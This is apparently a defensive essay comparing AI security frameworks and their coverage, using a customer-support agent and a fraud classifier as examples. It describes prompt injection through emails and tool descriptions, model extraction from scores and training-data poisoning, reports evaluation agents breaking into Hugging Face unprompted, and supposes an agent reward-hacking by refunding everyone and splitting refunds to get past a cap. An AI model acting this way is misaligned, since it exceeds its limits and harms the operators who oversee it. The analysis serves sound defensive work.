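Summaries of ASI10 differ on where the danger comes from. Auth0 describes compromised agents that leave their intended scope. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes compromised or malicious agents that act as "autonomous insider threats". The summary on the felipepenha site also includes loss of control and unsafe behaviour that emerges by itself, without an outsider.

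In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had directed them.

A team that makes a threat model in the usual way, by marking where outsiders' data enters and asking what an attacker could do there, would probably miss such a case. For ASI10, the team has to list the agent itself as a possible source of harm, as a bank does with its employees. The support agent could become a minor example even without a hidden email. Suppose its developers reward it for closing conversations quickly, and it learns that customers stop writing once they have received a refund, so it starts refunding everyone who complains.

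A filter for malicious input does nothing here, because the input isn't malicious. The refund cap works exactly as it would against an injected instruction. Respan describes Excessive Agency as covering damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved. Containment doesn't depend on the cause either, which is the best argument for choosing it over detection. However, the cap has to hold against an agent that looks for ways around it, which is harder than holding against one that has made a mistake. A limit of $50 per refund fails if the agent can split a $400 payment into eight refunds.

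### Predictive AI and the dormant draft

Neither list was written for the fraud classifier, which contains no language model, but its owner can still borrow from them. HackerDNA describes Data and Model Poisoning as applying to any continuous-learning pipeline that takes in content without validating it, which fairly describes the weekly retraining on customers' reports. But the control is as weak here as it was for language models. Claim-Check-Act does not transfer at all, because the authoritative answer to whether a payment is fraudulent arrives weeks later, and only if the cardholder complains. Neither list has an entry for transactions shaped to evade the classifier.

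A third OWASP list, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, fits the classifier better. Its entries include input manipulation (which corresponds to evasion), data poisoning and membership inference. It would cover most of the attacks on the classifier that the floor missed.

The list is still a draft. OWASP labels it "Draft release v0.3", and in July 2026 its project page still carried a notice that the draft was changing frequently. But work on it appears to have stalled. The welcome page of the OWASP (2023) project wiki was last edited on August 24, 2023, and the copy in *OWASP ML Security Top 10* by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, still has identifiers from 2023. ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls the list dormant and says that this leaves coverage of traditional machine learning thin. Work may be continuing elsewhere, but "dormant"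 is a fair description after three years without a finished version. Meanwhile, OWASP says it gave flagship status in March 2025 to its GenAI Security Project and its AI Exchange, a wider guide to AI security.

Organisations still use the draft. The research institute RAND links security controls to its entries, but a linked control may not stop the attack. For example, RAND lists encryption of data in transit as a control relevant to membership inference. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the scores on their way to a customer, such as a shop. But the attacker may be the shop itself, which can decrypt the scores and compare them.

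## Control sets that extend a general security baseline to AI

RAND attached controls to a list of attacks that OWASP had drafted, whereas NIST is writing overlays for AI that consist of controls from the start. The payment company can learn from a list of risks that customers can poison its training data, but it has to decide how to respond. A control overlay specifies which measures to take, so an assessor can check whether the company has taken them.

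NIST draws these measures from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), as the catalogue is titled, addresses threats including hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters. Each control opens with a requirement, which often has blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in. RA-05, for example, requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities at a frequency it chooses. Assessors check a system against the requirement and parameters, using the discussion that follows to interpret both. Many controls also have enhancements, which are stricter additions numbered in brackets.

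Few systems need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines for systems whose failure would cause limited, serious or severe harm. The baseline for serious harm, which NIST calls moderate, contains nearly three hundred controls and enhancements. Overlay writers can adapt a baseline by adding, modifying or removing controls and filling in parameters (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*).

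### How NIST derives the overlay for predictive AI

NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers, and has made the most progress on predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives resume review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive AI, so the fraud classifier belongs here too. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of this overlay for a workshop. The method has three steps:

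1. Map the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have. NIST assumes that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the way the organisation uses AI.

The outline's two example uses are a company predicting machine failures from sensor data and an employer screening resumes with a model it updates after interviews and hires. Like the fraud classifier, the hiring model takes input written by outsiders and keeps learning after release. It is better protected against false labels, though, because the employer decides who counts as a successful hire.

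Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software. For model poisoning, for example, they list eleven existing controls, including least privilege, input validation and integrity checks. Their next step is a gap analysis, in which an organisation compares such a list with the controls it already has. They only pose questions for this step. One is which AI-specific risks the existing controls do not address, and the value of the overlay depends largely on the answer.

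### Eleven controls from the existing catalogue

The outline works through eleven example controls. The table puts NIST's attack identifiers into words and shortens its guidance.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Attacks NIST links to it | What the new guidance asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Yes | Data and model poisoning | Minimum access for people, services, models and pipelines |
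| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning | Models, data and pipelines in the recorded configuration |
| CM-04 Impact Analyses | Yes | Evasion | Analysis of how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| RA-05 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Targeted and model poisoning | Scans that include machine-learning libraries and model files |
| SI-04(02) Automated Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Model extraction | Detection of poisoning, evasion and extraction attempts |
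| SA-11(02) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks | Up-to-date knowledge of threats to the model, data and tools |
| SA-15(01) Quality Metrics | No | Evasion | Metrics that a model must meet before deployment |
| SA-15(08) Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Evasion | Lessons from earlier deployments |
| SC-05(03) Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Model extraction | Alerts for activity outside known limits |
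| SC-07(10) Prevent Exfiltration | No | Privacy attacks, including extraction and membership inference | Protection against leaks through the model's use, and tests for them |
| SI-03(08) Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Model poisoning | Checks for system commands in incoming data |

All eleven controls already exist in SP 800-53. NIST's summary table shows whether each control's requirement, parameters or discussion changed. It lists changes only to the discussion for ten of the controls, and to both the discussion and a parameter for RA-05. It lists no changes to the requirements.

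The parameter in RA-05 sets how often to scan. NIST sets it to "at system deployment", after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines. Since the classifier retrains every week, the company has to decide whether a routine retraining is a significant change and, if it is, scan every week. The scan may find an outdated machine-learning library, but it will not detect false fraud reports, even though NIST links the control to targeted poisoning.

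NIST links four of the eleven controls to evasion: impact analyses, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information. These help an organisation learn about the problem but don't make the model harder to fool, which is understandable while resistance to evasion remains an open problem. Quality metrics come closest to a firm requirement, because NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses them, and they can include resilience to known attacks. The payment company could require that a tester with 1,000 queries gets fewer than 5% of blocked payments approved. However, the company sets this limit itself, and would still comply if it chose 95%.

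NIST presents the eleven as examples of the level of detail it intends, and some of the links look provisional. For instance, the guidance on automated monitoring mentions poisoning, evasion and information extraction, but NIST links the control only to model extraction.

### Whether guidance on an old control adds coverage

Such an overlay arguably adds very little. If no requirement changes, a system that passed its assessment before the overlay should also pass after it. The new guidance is also mildly worded. Organisations "consider" giving each service its own identity, and metrics "can include" resilience to attacks. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as suit them. Pillitteri and Vassilev had themselves complained that guidelines for AI are often very high-level, and they wanted ones that assessors could apply consistently.

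This argument doesn't account for which controls were chosen. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so a company that has implemented only that baseline would have to add them, even if NIST wrote the requirements years ago. The argument is stronger for the other five, because the company already has those controls and receives only an explanation.

Explaining how a very general requirement applies to AI can still matter. In *Threats through use*, an older page of its AI Exchange, OWASP compares its advice on monitoring a model with the logging and monitoring controls in ISO 27002, an international standard. OWASP concludes that ISO 27002 covers the advice "fully", but adds that the monitoring has to look for patterns typical of attacks on AI, on which the standard gives no details. A company could satisfy ISO 27002 by watching for failed logins and never notice a shop that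 sends hundreds of nearly identical payments to the scoring interface. For this company, guidance to look for such a series would add something the standard lacks.

Guidance can reasonably count as controlled coverage if following it would lead an engineer to build or test something specific that the requirement alone would not. Two of the eleven controls illustrate this rule.

**Least privilege (AC-06).** This control is in the moderate baseline, so the payment company already limits access to what each task requires. But suppose all its machine-learning software uses one shared account to read payments, edit labels, train the model and return scores. An assessor who thinks of the software as one application might accept that.

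NIST's guidance suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, each restricted to specific data, model files and computing resources. Under this guidance, the company would let the scoring service read the model file but not replace it or access the labels. An attacker who takes over the scoring service, the part most exposed to outsiders, could no longer poison the model. A tester can confirm this by logging in as the scoring service and trying to change a label.

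That is specific enough to count, but it adds only a little, because a careful engineer could have inferred it from the original requirement. It also helps only against intruders. NIST links the control to data poisoning in general, but it doesn't stop false fraud reports, which reach the training store through the account that is supposed to write them.

**Prevent exfiltration (SC-07(10)).** This enhancement, which is outside the moderate baseline, requires an organisation to stop information from leaving its systems without permission and to test its protections periodically. In an ordinary network, a team would look for large transfers to unknown addresses and would have no reason to worry about the classifier, which sends one number per payment to shops entitled to it.

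NIST's discussion extends the requirement to information about the model and its training data that leaks "as a function of application usage", so engineers have to treat the model's scores as a possible leak. Extracting a logistic model with thirty inputs takes only 31 scores, too few to trigger an alarm for large transfers. The overlay therefore covers a threat that most teams would not have read into the old requirement.

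The outline gives less guidance on what to do about it. It tells organisations to look for places where an attacker could introduce data that makes the model reveal more, citing a sentence from the generative AI part of AI 100-2. It does not tell the company to withhold or round the scores, and it also leaves the company to decide how often to test.

The company would have to design the test itself. It could give a tester a shop's account and 1,000 queries, then measure how well the tester's copy of the model predicts the original's decisions. The comparison needs to include plenty of blocked payments, because if the company blocks one payment in a thousand, a worthless copy that approves everything agrees with the original 99.9% of the time. By the rule above, the guidance provides controlled coverage for detecting leaks, because it requires a test that the company would not otherwise run,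 but only named coverage for preventing them.

### New controls and the state of the project

The outline lists 48 further controls and enhancements that NIST may include. One is differential privacy, SI-19(06), the main defence against membership inference. SP 800-53 already describes it as adding noise to results before an organisation reports them, but the defence for a trained model adds noise during training. A few sentences of guidance on this difference could be more useful than a new control.

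Other candidates have less to do with AI. Automatic voltage controls, PE-09(02), protect a data centre whether or not it runs a model. SI-10(05), which restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats, would be hard to apply to resumes from the public. False fraud reports have no obvious control. The closest may be SI-18, which covers the quality of personal information, if a report about somebody's payment counts as personal information.

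NIST may well fill some of these gaps. It asked reviewers to identify them, including any controls the overlay needs that SP 800-53 lacks. It set a February 13, 2026 deadline for comments that could shape the first public draft.

That draft is late. NIST planned to release NISTIR 8605, which explains the method, and NISTIR 8605A, the predictive AI overlay, for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the January outline and a concept paper from August 2025, but no public draft of either report. Volumes on generative AI, developers and agents were to follow, with the whole series final in 2027 if resources allowed. According to the page, the project took its current name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead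 of "Artificial Intelligence".

The taxonomy behind the overlay is also being revised. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until December 18.

The support agent's owner has even less guidance to draw on. The generative AI use case that Pillitteri and Vassilev describe covers a company's own staff, who might use a model to summarise documents, so it would be a poor fit for a tool that answers customers. The volume on agents comes last in NIST's planned order.

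### Three other designs

An organisation that needs AI controls now can choose from several finished sets. OWASP publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which began with *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). The European standards body ETSI has issued EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

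| Document | Current version | What it requires | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Verification Standard | 1.0; version 1.01 in development | 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters and three levels | Code reviews, penetration tests or audits, with suggested steps and evidence for each requirement |
| AI Controls Matrix | 1.1, June 2026 | 247 control objectives in 18 domains | Assessment and audit materials; a public registry |
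| EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | 72 provisions under 13 principles | A separate specification for conformance assessment, TS 104 216 |

The AI Security Verification Standard follows the model of the ASVS, OWASP's standard for ordinary applications. Its requirements read like instructions to a tester, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can find the schedule and check when the support agent's credentials last changed, but the wording would also allow a schedule of once every ten years. OWASP advises most production systems to meet at least Level 2, which is meant for customer-facing AI, personal data and consequential decisions. Both example systems fall under Level 2.

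Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard's chapter on agents includes execution budgets, circuit breakers and human approval of high-impact actions. The LLM Top 10 recommends these controls too, and the standard puts them in a form that a tester can check one by one. Beard argues that the standard lets companies turn good intentions into evidence. This is true of evidence that a control exists, but not necessarily of evidence that it works. For example, the standard also calls for screening the responses of certain tools for hidden instructions, and a tester can quickly confirm that an agent has such a screen without learning how many instructions get through.

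Of the 72 provisions in ETSI's standard, 23 contain only recommendations ("should") and no requirements ("shall"). One requirement is that developers and operators ensure AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it sets no test or threshold. No fraud classifier could meet this requirement literally, so assessors will presumably accept a serious attempt. ETSI concedes elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

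The distinction between "shall" and "should" matters for model theft. ETSI says that a developer who offers an interface to outside customers "shall" apply controls against attacks through it, and gives a query rate limit as an example. The payment company could meet this provision with a generous limit, and an attacker could still steal its logistic model with 31 queries. Evaluating whether customers could reverse engineer the model from its scores would reveal the problem, but ETSI says only that developers "should" do this.

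Other ETSI provisions fit the classifier better than anything in OWASP's two finished AI lists. They require developers to check and sanitise data when they design a model and whenever they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which includes the weekly retraining. ETSI does not specify the check, so the company would still have to work out how to recognise a false report.

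The AI Controls Matrix is broader than the other two because it covers general security as well as AI. It builds on the Cloud Security Alliance's earlier matrix for cloud services, and its first version had 243 objectives. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the assessment, audit and mapping materials in version 1.1 as being just as important as the additional objectives. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a planned annex to the matrix, with validation protocols due by the end of 2026, pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and public registry entries in the second half. The annex had no specific control text when the plan appeared.

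### How the floor determines what an overlay can add

How much an overlay adds depends strongly on what the organisation already had. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its matrix with AIUC-1, another AI security standard, which deliberately leaves general security to frameworks such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It found that AIUC-1 fully matched 28% of the matrix's objectives, had no match for 104 of them (42%), and partially matched the rest.

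Of those 104 objectives, 97 concern ordinary enterprise security, such as physical security, staff and business continuity, and seven are specific to AI. For a company that has only AIUC-1, the matrix adds all 104, which AIUC-1 lacks entirely. If the company also has the general frameworks that AIUC-1 relies on, and they cover the 97, the matrix adds only seven, less than 3% of its objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance was assessing its own product, and the partial matches would add something in both cases, but neither fact explains a difference as large as that between 104 and seven.

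The seven would shrink further if the OWASP Top Ten were the floor. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they include secure model serialization, meaning the safe storage and loading of model files. The Top Ten already covers much of that under A08. AIUC-1 and the Top Ten therefore leave different gaps, and an overlay written for one may repeat part of the other.

SP 800-53 is a much more comprehensive floor than the OWASP Top Ten. Compared with the Top Ten, the LLM Top 10 adds spending caps to prevent runaway token bills. SP 800-53's moderate baseline already includes denial-of-service protection (SC-05), so relative to that baseline, its spending caps mainly add a reminder to count tokens.

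Even some objectives written for AI overlap with this floor. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links one of the matrix's Model Security objectives to AC-03, the older control on access enforcement. But a floor with more controls makes less difference to the hardest threats. The moderate baseline includes input validation, which could in theory cover both evasive payments and false fraud reports. In practice, like the Top Ten's Insecure Design category, it doesn't specify which payments or reports an engineer should reject.

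Adding little to an extensive baseline therefore doesn't make an overlay poor. NIST's outline adds little partly because it assumes that organisations already meet the moderate baseline, and NIST asked reviewers whether that assumption is right. A company that relies on a Top Ten penetration test cannot assume it meets that baseline. NIST may include an enhancement in the overlay without its base control because it assumes the organisation already has the base control in place. The payment company could then test whether its scores reveal the model, as suggested in SC-07(10), but leave its network boundary unprotected, so that an intruder could copy the model file.

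## Counting what an overlay adds by mapping frameworks to one another

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix added either 104 or seven objectives to AIUC-1, depending on what a company already had. Figures like these come from a crosswalk, a table that someone makes by going through two frameworks entry by entry and deciding which entries match.

### Making and reading a crosswalk

A crosswalk lists, for each entry in one framework, the entries in another that address the same problem. A good crosswalk also records how close each match is. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses three grades to compare possible threats with existing frameworks. A threat is "covered" if a framework fully describes how the attack works, "partial" if a framework has a suitable category that lacks precision, and "novel" if no framework describes it adequately.

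Without such grades, readers can easily mistake a partial match for a full one. Cross-site scripting in the OWASP Top Ten matches Improper Output Handling in the LLM Top 10, but the LLM entry also covers terminals and image links. A team that has fixed its cross-site scripting could mark that row as covered and still leak customers' addresses through image links.

Many threats match several entries. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a mapping page for one of its sample projects, tells developers to give each risk exactly one LLM code and to record any further categories in a separate field. This prevents double counting. For example, the refund instruction hidden in an email involves both prompt injection and excessive agency but is counted as one threat.

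Percentages from a crosswalk also depend on the direction of the mapping. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, from TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance mappings, finds that five entries of the 2025 LLM Top 10 map directly to the web Top Ten, and reports 62% coverage. In the opposite direction, it also finds five direct matches but reports 50%, because it divides by ten web entries instead of eight LLM entries.

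Neither figure is very reliable. The LLM list has ten entries, not eight. The company says the gaps on the web side are concentrated in server-side request forgery, which stopped being a separate category in 2025. It also reports "0 gaps found" in both directions, above text that counts three gaps in one direction and five in the other.

### A formula for added coverage

It's better to compare both frameworks with a third list, made up of the threats that a particular organisation faces. Let $T$ be that list, $F$ the floor and $O$ the overlay, and let $C_g(F)$ stand for the threats in $T$ that the floor covers at grade $g$. Then

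$$\text{added coverage} = \frac{|C_g(O) \setminus C_g(F)|}{|T|}$$

The numerator is the number of threats that the overlay covers and the floor does not. The same grade of coverage has to count for both frameworks, because otherwise the one with the easier test gets a better score.

For the support agent and the fraud classifier, $T$ is the list of twenty threats. On the strict reading, the floor covers nine of them. The overlay, which combines the LLM Top 10 and the Agentic Top 10, covers seven more, all concerning the agent.

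| Threat | Entries that name it | Do they prescribe a control that stops it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Refund ordered by text hidden in an email | LLM01, ASI01 | Partly: limits on tools reduce the loss |
| 7. Refund tool with more authority than the user | LLM03, ASI02 | Yes: the tool runs with the customer's permissions |
| 8. Planted document in the retrieval store | LLM05, LLM09 | Partly: permissions don't stop a document that its author may submit |
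| 9. Extraction of hidden context | LLM08 | Yes: secrets and access decisions stay out of the prompt |
| 10. Confident false statement of policy | LLM07 | No: nothing specific for free text |
| 11. Runaway token cost | LLM06 | Yes: a spending cap per task |
| 12. Injected instruction kept in memory | ASI06 | Partly: limits on tools reduce the loss |

The added coverage is therefore 7/20, or 35%, and the floor and overlay together cover sixteen threats. The other four (16 to 19) are false fraud reports, shaped transactions, model copying and membership inference. They all concern the classifier, but OWASP wrote the two lists for language models and agents.

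An assessor who ignored that limit could count two of the four attacks, because the LLM Top 10 mentions data poisoning and model theft. The total would rise to eighteen, although neither entry contains a control that would stop the attack on the classifier. An overlay for predictive AI is the better way to cover the four attacks. NIST's January outline links at least one control to each, so adding it would bring the total at the named grade to twenty.

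### The same threats at a stricter grade

The 35% figure overstates what the overlay adds, because its seven threats only had to fit a category, while the floor's nine had to pass a stricter test, close to controlled coverage.

An assessor could make the comparison fairer by relaxing the test for the floor. The Top Ten partly matches threats 7, 8, 9 and 11. If the assessor counts those as named, the floor covers thirteen threats and the overlay adds only three. If the assessor also accepts that Insecure Design names every threat, the floor covers all twenty and the overlay adds nothing.

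Under the stricter test, the overlay gets full credit for only the three threats marked "yes" in the table.

| Way of counting | Floor | Overlay adds | Total | Added coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on the strict reading, overlay at the named grade | 9 | 7 | 16 | 35% |
| As above, but the floor's partial matches count | 13 | 3 | 16 | 15% |
| Insecure Design names everything | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
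| Both at the controlled grade | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15% |

The figure of 15% appears twice, for two sets with no threats in common. In the second row, the overlay adds the hidden refund instruction, the false statement of policy and the instruction in memory. The floor doesn't describe these problems, and nobody can fully fix them. In the last row, the overlay adds the refund tool, the hidden context and the token bill, which the floor partly describes and an engineer can fix this month. Readers can't see this difference from the percentage without the list of threats.

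Adding NIST's outline would not raise the number of threats at the controlled grade above twelve, because it earns at most partial credit for the four remaining threats to the classifier. The floor and all three overlays would therefore name every threat on the list and prescribe a full control for 60% of them.

### How the list of threats decides the result

All these figures depend on $T$, so whoever writes $T$ can change them without changing either framework. The shop's own list would contain only the twelve threats to the support agent. The floor covers five of those and the overlay adds the other seven, so the added coverage is 7/12, or 58%. The payment company's list would contain only the eight threats to the classifier, and the same overlay would add 0%. The 35% is an average over the two organisations, too low for the shop and too high for the payment company.

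The added coverage also depends on how finely $T$ divides threats. Suppose $T$ replaces the hidden refund instruction with five versions of it, placed in the body of an email, an attachment, an image, a voice message and invisible characters. The list grows to 24 threats, of which the overlay names eleven that the floor does not cover. The added coverage rises from 35% to 46%, although nobody is any safer.

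Shen and colleagues sensibly merge two candidate threats if they share a root cause and an attack surface, and split a candidate if its versions work differently or need different countermeasures. By that rule, the five versions would probably merge into two or three rather than one, because a filter for invisible characters doesn't stop a spoken instruction.

An organisation can also weight threats by their expected cost instead of counting them all equally. That is closer to what its managers want to know, but it requires estimating how often each attack happens and what it costs, and for attacks on models those estimates are mostly guesses.

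### Disagreement between assessors

Two careful assessors will not grade twenty threats identically. Suppose a second assessor disagrees with three of the floor's grades. She considers the refund tool fully covered and gives partial credit for copying the model and for membership inference. All three of her grades are defensible. The two assessors agree on seventeen out of twenty, or 85%.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would result if each assessor handed out the same number of each grade at random. The first assessor gave nine threats full credit, four partial credit and seven none, and the second gave ten, five and five. So

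$$p_e = \frac{9 \times 10 + 4 \times 5 + 7 \times 5}{20^2} = 0.3625, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.3625}{1 - 0.3625} \approx 0.76$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.76 is quite good. The assessors' disagreements also have little effect on the result. With the second assessor's grades, the floor covers ten threats and the overlay adds six, which lowers the added coverage from 35% to 30%.

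Using a different matching rule distorts the count far more than disagreeing about one threat. If the second assessor had read Insecure Design loosely, the added coverage would have been zero. Anyone who publishes a crosswalk should therefore state the matching rule before reporting how well the assessors agreed, since two people who share a bad rule can still have a high kappa.

### Frameworks scored against their own lists

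An overlay always does well if its own entries serve as $T$. It covers every threat by definition, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{added coverage} = 1 - \frac{|C_g(F)|}{|T|}$$

and the quality of the overlay no longer matters. The LLM Top 10 restates one web risk and extends six. If only the restated risk counts as covered by the floor, the LLM Top 10 adds 90% of its own list. If the extended ones count too, it adds 30%. Ten useless pages with the same headings would get the same scores.

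Published comparisons often have this problem. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates existing frameworks and Cisco's own on seven dimensions. The table below counts these ratings. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the NIST entry is the taxonomy of attacks in AI 100-2.

| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
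| Cisco | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| "Industry" | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| OWASP | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Cisco's perfect score follows from the choice of dimensions. Chang and colleagues designed the framework around five goals, including combining content harms with security threats and covering an AI system's whole life cycle, multiple agents, and different kinds of media. Five of the seven dimensions restate those goals: content safety, unified integration, life cycle, agents and tools, and multiple media. On the other two, AI security and supply chain, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS each get one "yes" and one "partial".

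The choice matters for content safety, where Cisco's framework lists 25 kinds of harmful content and OWASP gets a "no". A company that runs a public chatbot may well care about this, but the payment company can ignore the row because its fraud classifier produces a number. The ratings also go out of date quickly. OWASP got a "no" for multiple media in December 2025, but by August 2026 its LLM Top 10 covered instructions hidden in images and audio.

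Chang and colleagues are right that each of the older frameworks covers only part of the field, and their 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques could be useful for drafting a threat list. The table is weak evidence that a company should choose Cisco's framework over another.

Shen and colleagues compare frameworks on a narrower subject, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect language models to outside tools. A tool's provider describes in plain language what the tool does, and the model uses the description to decide when to call it. An attacker who controls the description can therefore influence the agent without changing any code. For example, if the shop's agent used an outside parcel-tracking tool, an attacker could write in the tool's description that every request must include the customer's address.

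The authors looked for possible failures in each part of the protocol, compared them with existing frameworks, and kept only those that somebody had demonstrated in a laboratory or in practice. The 38 threats that remained make up their own list, which therefore covers all of them. They rate OWASP's two lists as covering these threats partially, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, as covering them indirectly, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as not covering them.

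Their method guarantees part of this result. If an existing framework covered a candidate, they recorded the match but didn't give the candidate its own number. Suppose they had started with 60 well-evidenced candidates, and OWASP's lists fully covered 22 of them. Those lists would have covered 37% of the original candidates but could not fully cover any of the 38 that remained. The rule makes sense for a list of what other frameworks lack, but it makes the list an unfair measure of how much they lack.

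The paper did not compare its candidates with the web Top Ten. Some of the 38 threats are ordinary, such as command injection, replayed sessions and stolen credentials, and one of the paper's five groups explicitly includes cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery. On the strict reading, the web Top Ten would cover several of these as a floor. The paper also says that no single entry in any existing framework adequately describes a 2025 flaw in the mcp-remote package, which let a malicious server run commands on a developer's computer through a crafted web address. But the web Top Ten lists operating-system command injection under A05, and the fix for the mcp-remote flaw is the usual one for that weakness.

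Their objection to the Agentic Top 10 is more convincing. In what they call a "rug pull" attack, a tool behaves well until a company has audited it, then changes. The attack fits several agentic entries, but none precisely. One of those entries is enough for a count at the named grade. But an engineer who needs a control has to read all of them and may still not find the obvious one, which is to record a hash of the approved tool description and refuse to load any description that doesn't match.

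### Ticks and version numbers

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four of OWASP's AI lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP suggests using it to find the controls that address a risk and to assess gaps in coverage. It works well for finding controls. If an auditor asks the shop about ISO 27001, its team can start by looking up which of that standard's controls relate to prompt injection.

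A crosswalk is less suitable for measuring gaps. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, pkgstats' April 2026 copy of the project's description, includes a "framework coverage matrix" for the three lists the crosswalk then contained. Ten consecutive rows, from MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act to a standard for industrial control systems, have a tick for every list. The ticks presumably mean that a mapping exists. A company can't use them to choose between frameworks, because the industrial standard gets the same three ticks as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

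A crosswalk can also go out of date when either framework changes. The April version used the 2025 LLM Top 10 and mapped to version 4.0.3 of OWASP's application verification standard, although version 5.0.0 had been out for eleven months. LLM06 has since changed meaning, so a team that looks up the code in the 2026 list may respond to a question about the agent's permissions by setting a spending cap.

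Copying errors do similar damage. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* prints a table of the list that is wrong from the fourth entry on. For example, it lists poisoning, which is LLM05 in OWASP's document, as LLM04. The article's text correctly puts Improper Output Handling tenth, but the table puts it sixth. A crosswalk should therefore give each entry's title and edition as well as its number.

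### Which language-model risks have a close CWE match

OWASP expanded the mappings in the 2026 LLM Top 10. Appendix A links each of the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Cyber Security News names eight, including MITRE's CWE, ATLAS and ATT&CK, two NIST documents and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. CWE is the most useful of these for comparing the LLM list with the floor, because OWASP builds the web Top Ten from CWEs.

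In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) made a mapping of this kind for the 2025 edition. For each of the ten risks, they searched MITRE's catalogue by keyword and through its hierarchy, and judged each candidate by its description, consequences and setting. They then grouped the results into ten classes of web threat. The table below gives their matches with the 2026 identifiers. The last column applies the rule used for the twenty threats, under which a match is close if fixing the weakness would stop most of the risk or if MITRE wrote the entry for that risk.

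| 2026 entry | CWEs that Singh and colleagues chose | How close |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 77, 79, 89, 94, 1427 | Close for 1427; the others are older kinds of injection |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 200 | Partial: stored records, but hardly memorised training data |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 306, 862 | Partial: missing checks, but not excessive autonomy |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | 494, 829 | Close: unverified or untrusted code |
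| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 345, 347 | Partial: forged data, but not false data from a genuine source |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 400, 834 | Close: exhausted resources and excessive loops |
| LLM07 Misinformation | None | None |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 200 | Partial: secrets that the prompt never needed |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 203, 208 | Partial: leaks through timing and differing responses, but not planted documents |
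| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 116, 502 | Close: missing encoding |

Nine of the ten risks have at least one match, but only four of the matches are close. Misinformation has none, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the way language models generate text rather than to a classical coding flaw. The poisoning row is the most misleading of the nine, because its two CWEs concern failures to check where data came from and whether a signature is valid, and the false fraud reports would pass both checks.

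The study's mapping also supplied search keywords for its literature review and helped determine which papers to include, so the review isn't an independent test of whether the matches are right.

Singh and colleagues claim more than a resemblance between web attacks and the risks of language models, writing that they "follow the same underlying attack mechanisms". David C's warning about such comparisons applies to the prompt injection row, since the fix for SQL injection (CWE-89) has no equivalent for prompts. Singh and colleagues count adversarial instructions in natural language among three unresolved challenges, so they presumably don't think a shared mechanism means a shared solution. A reader who sees only the table of matches could easily assume that it does.

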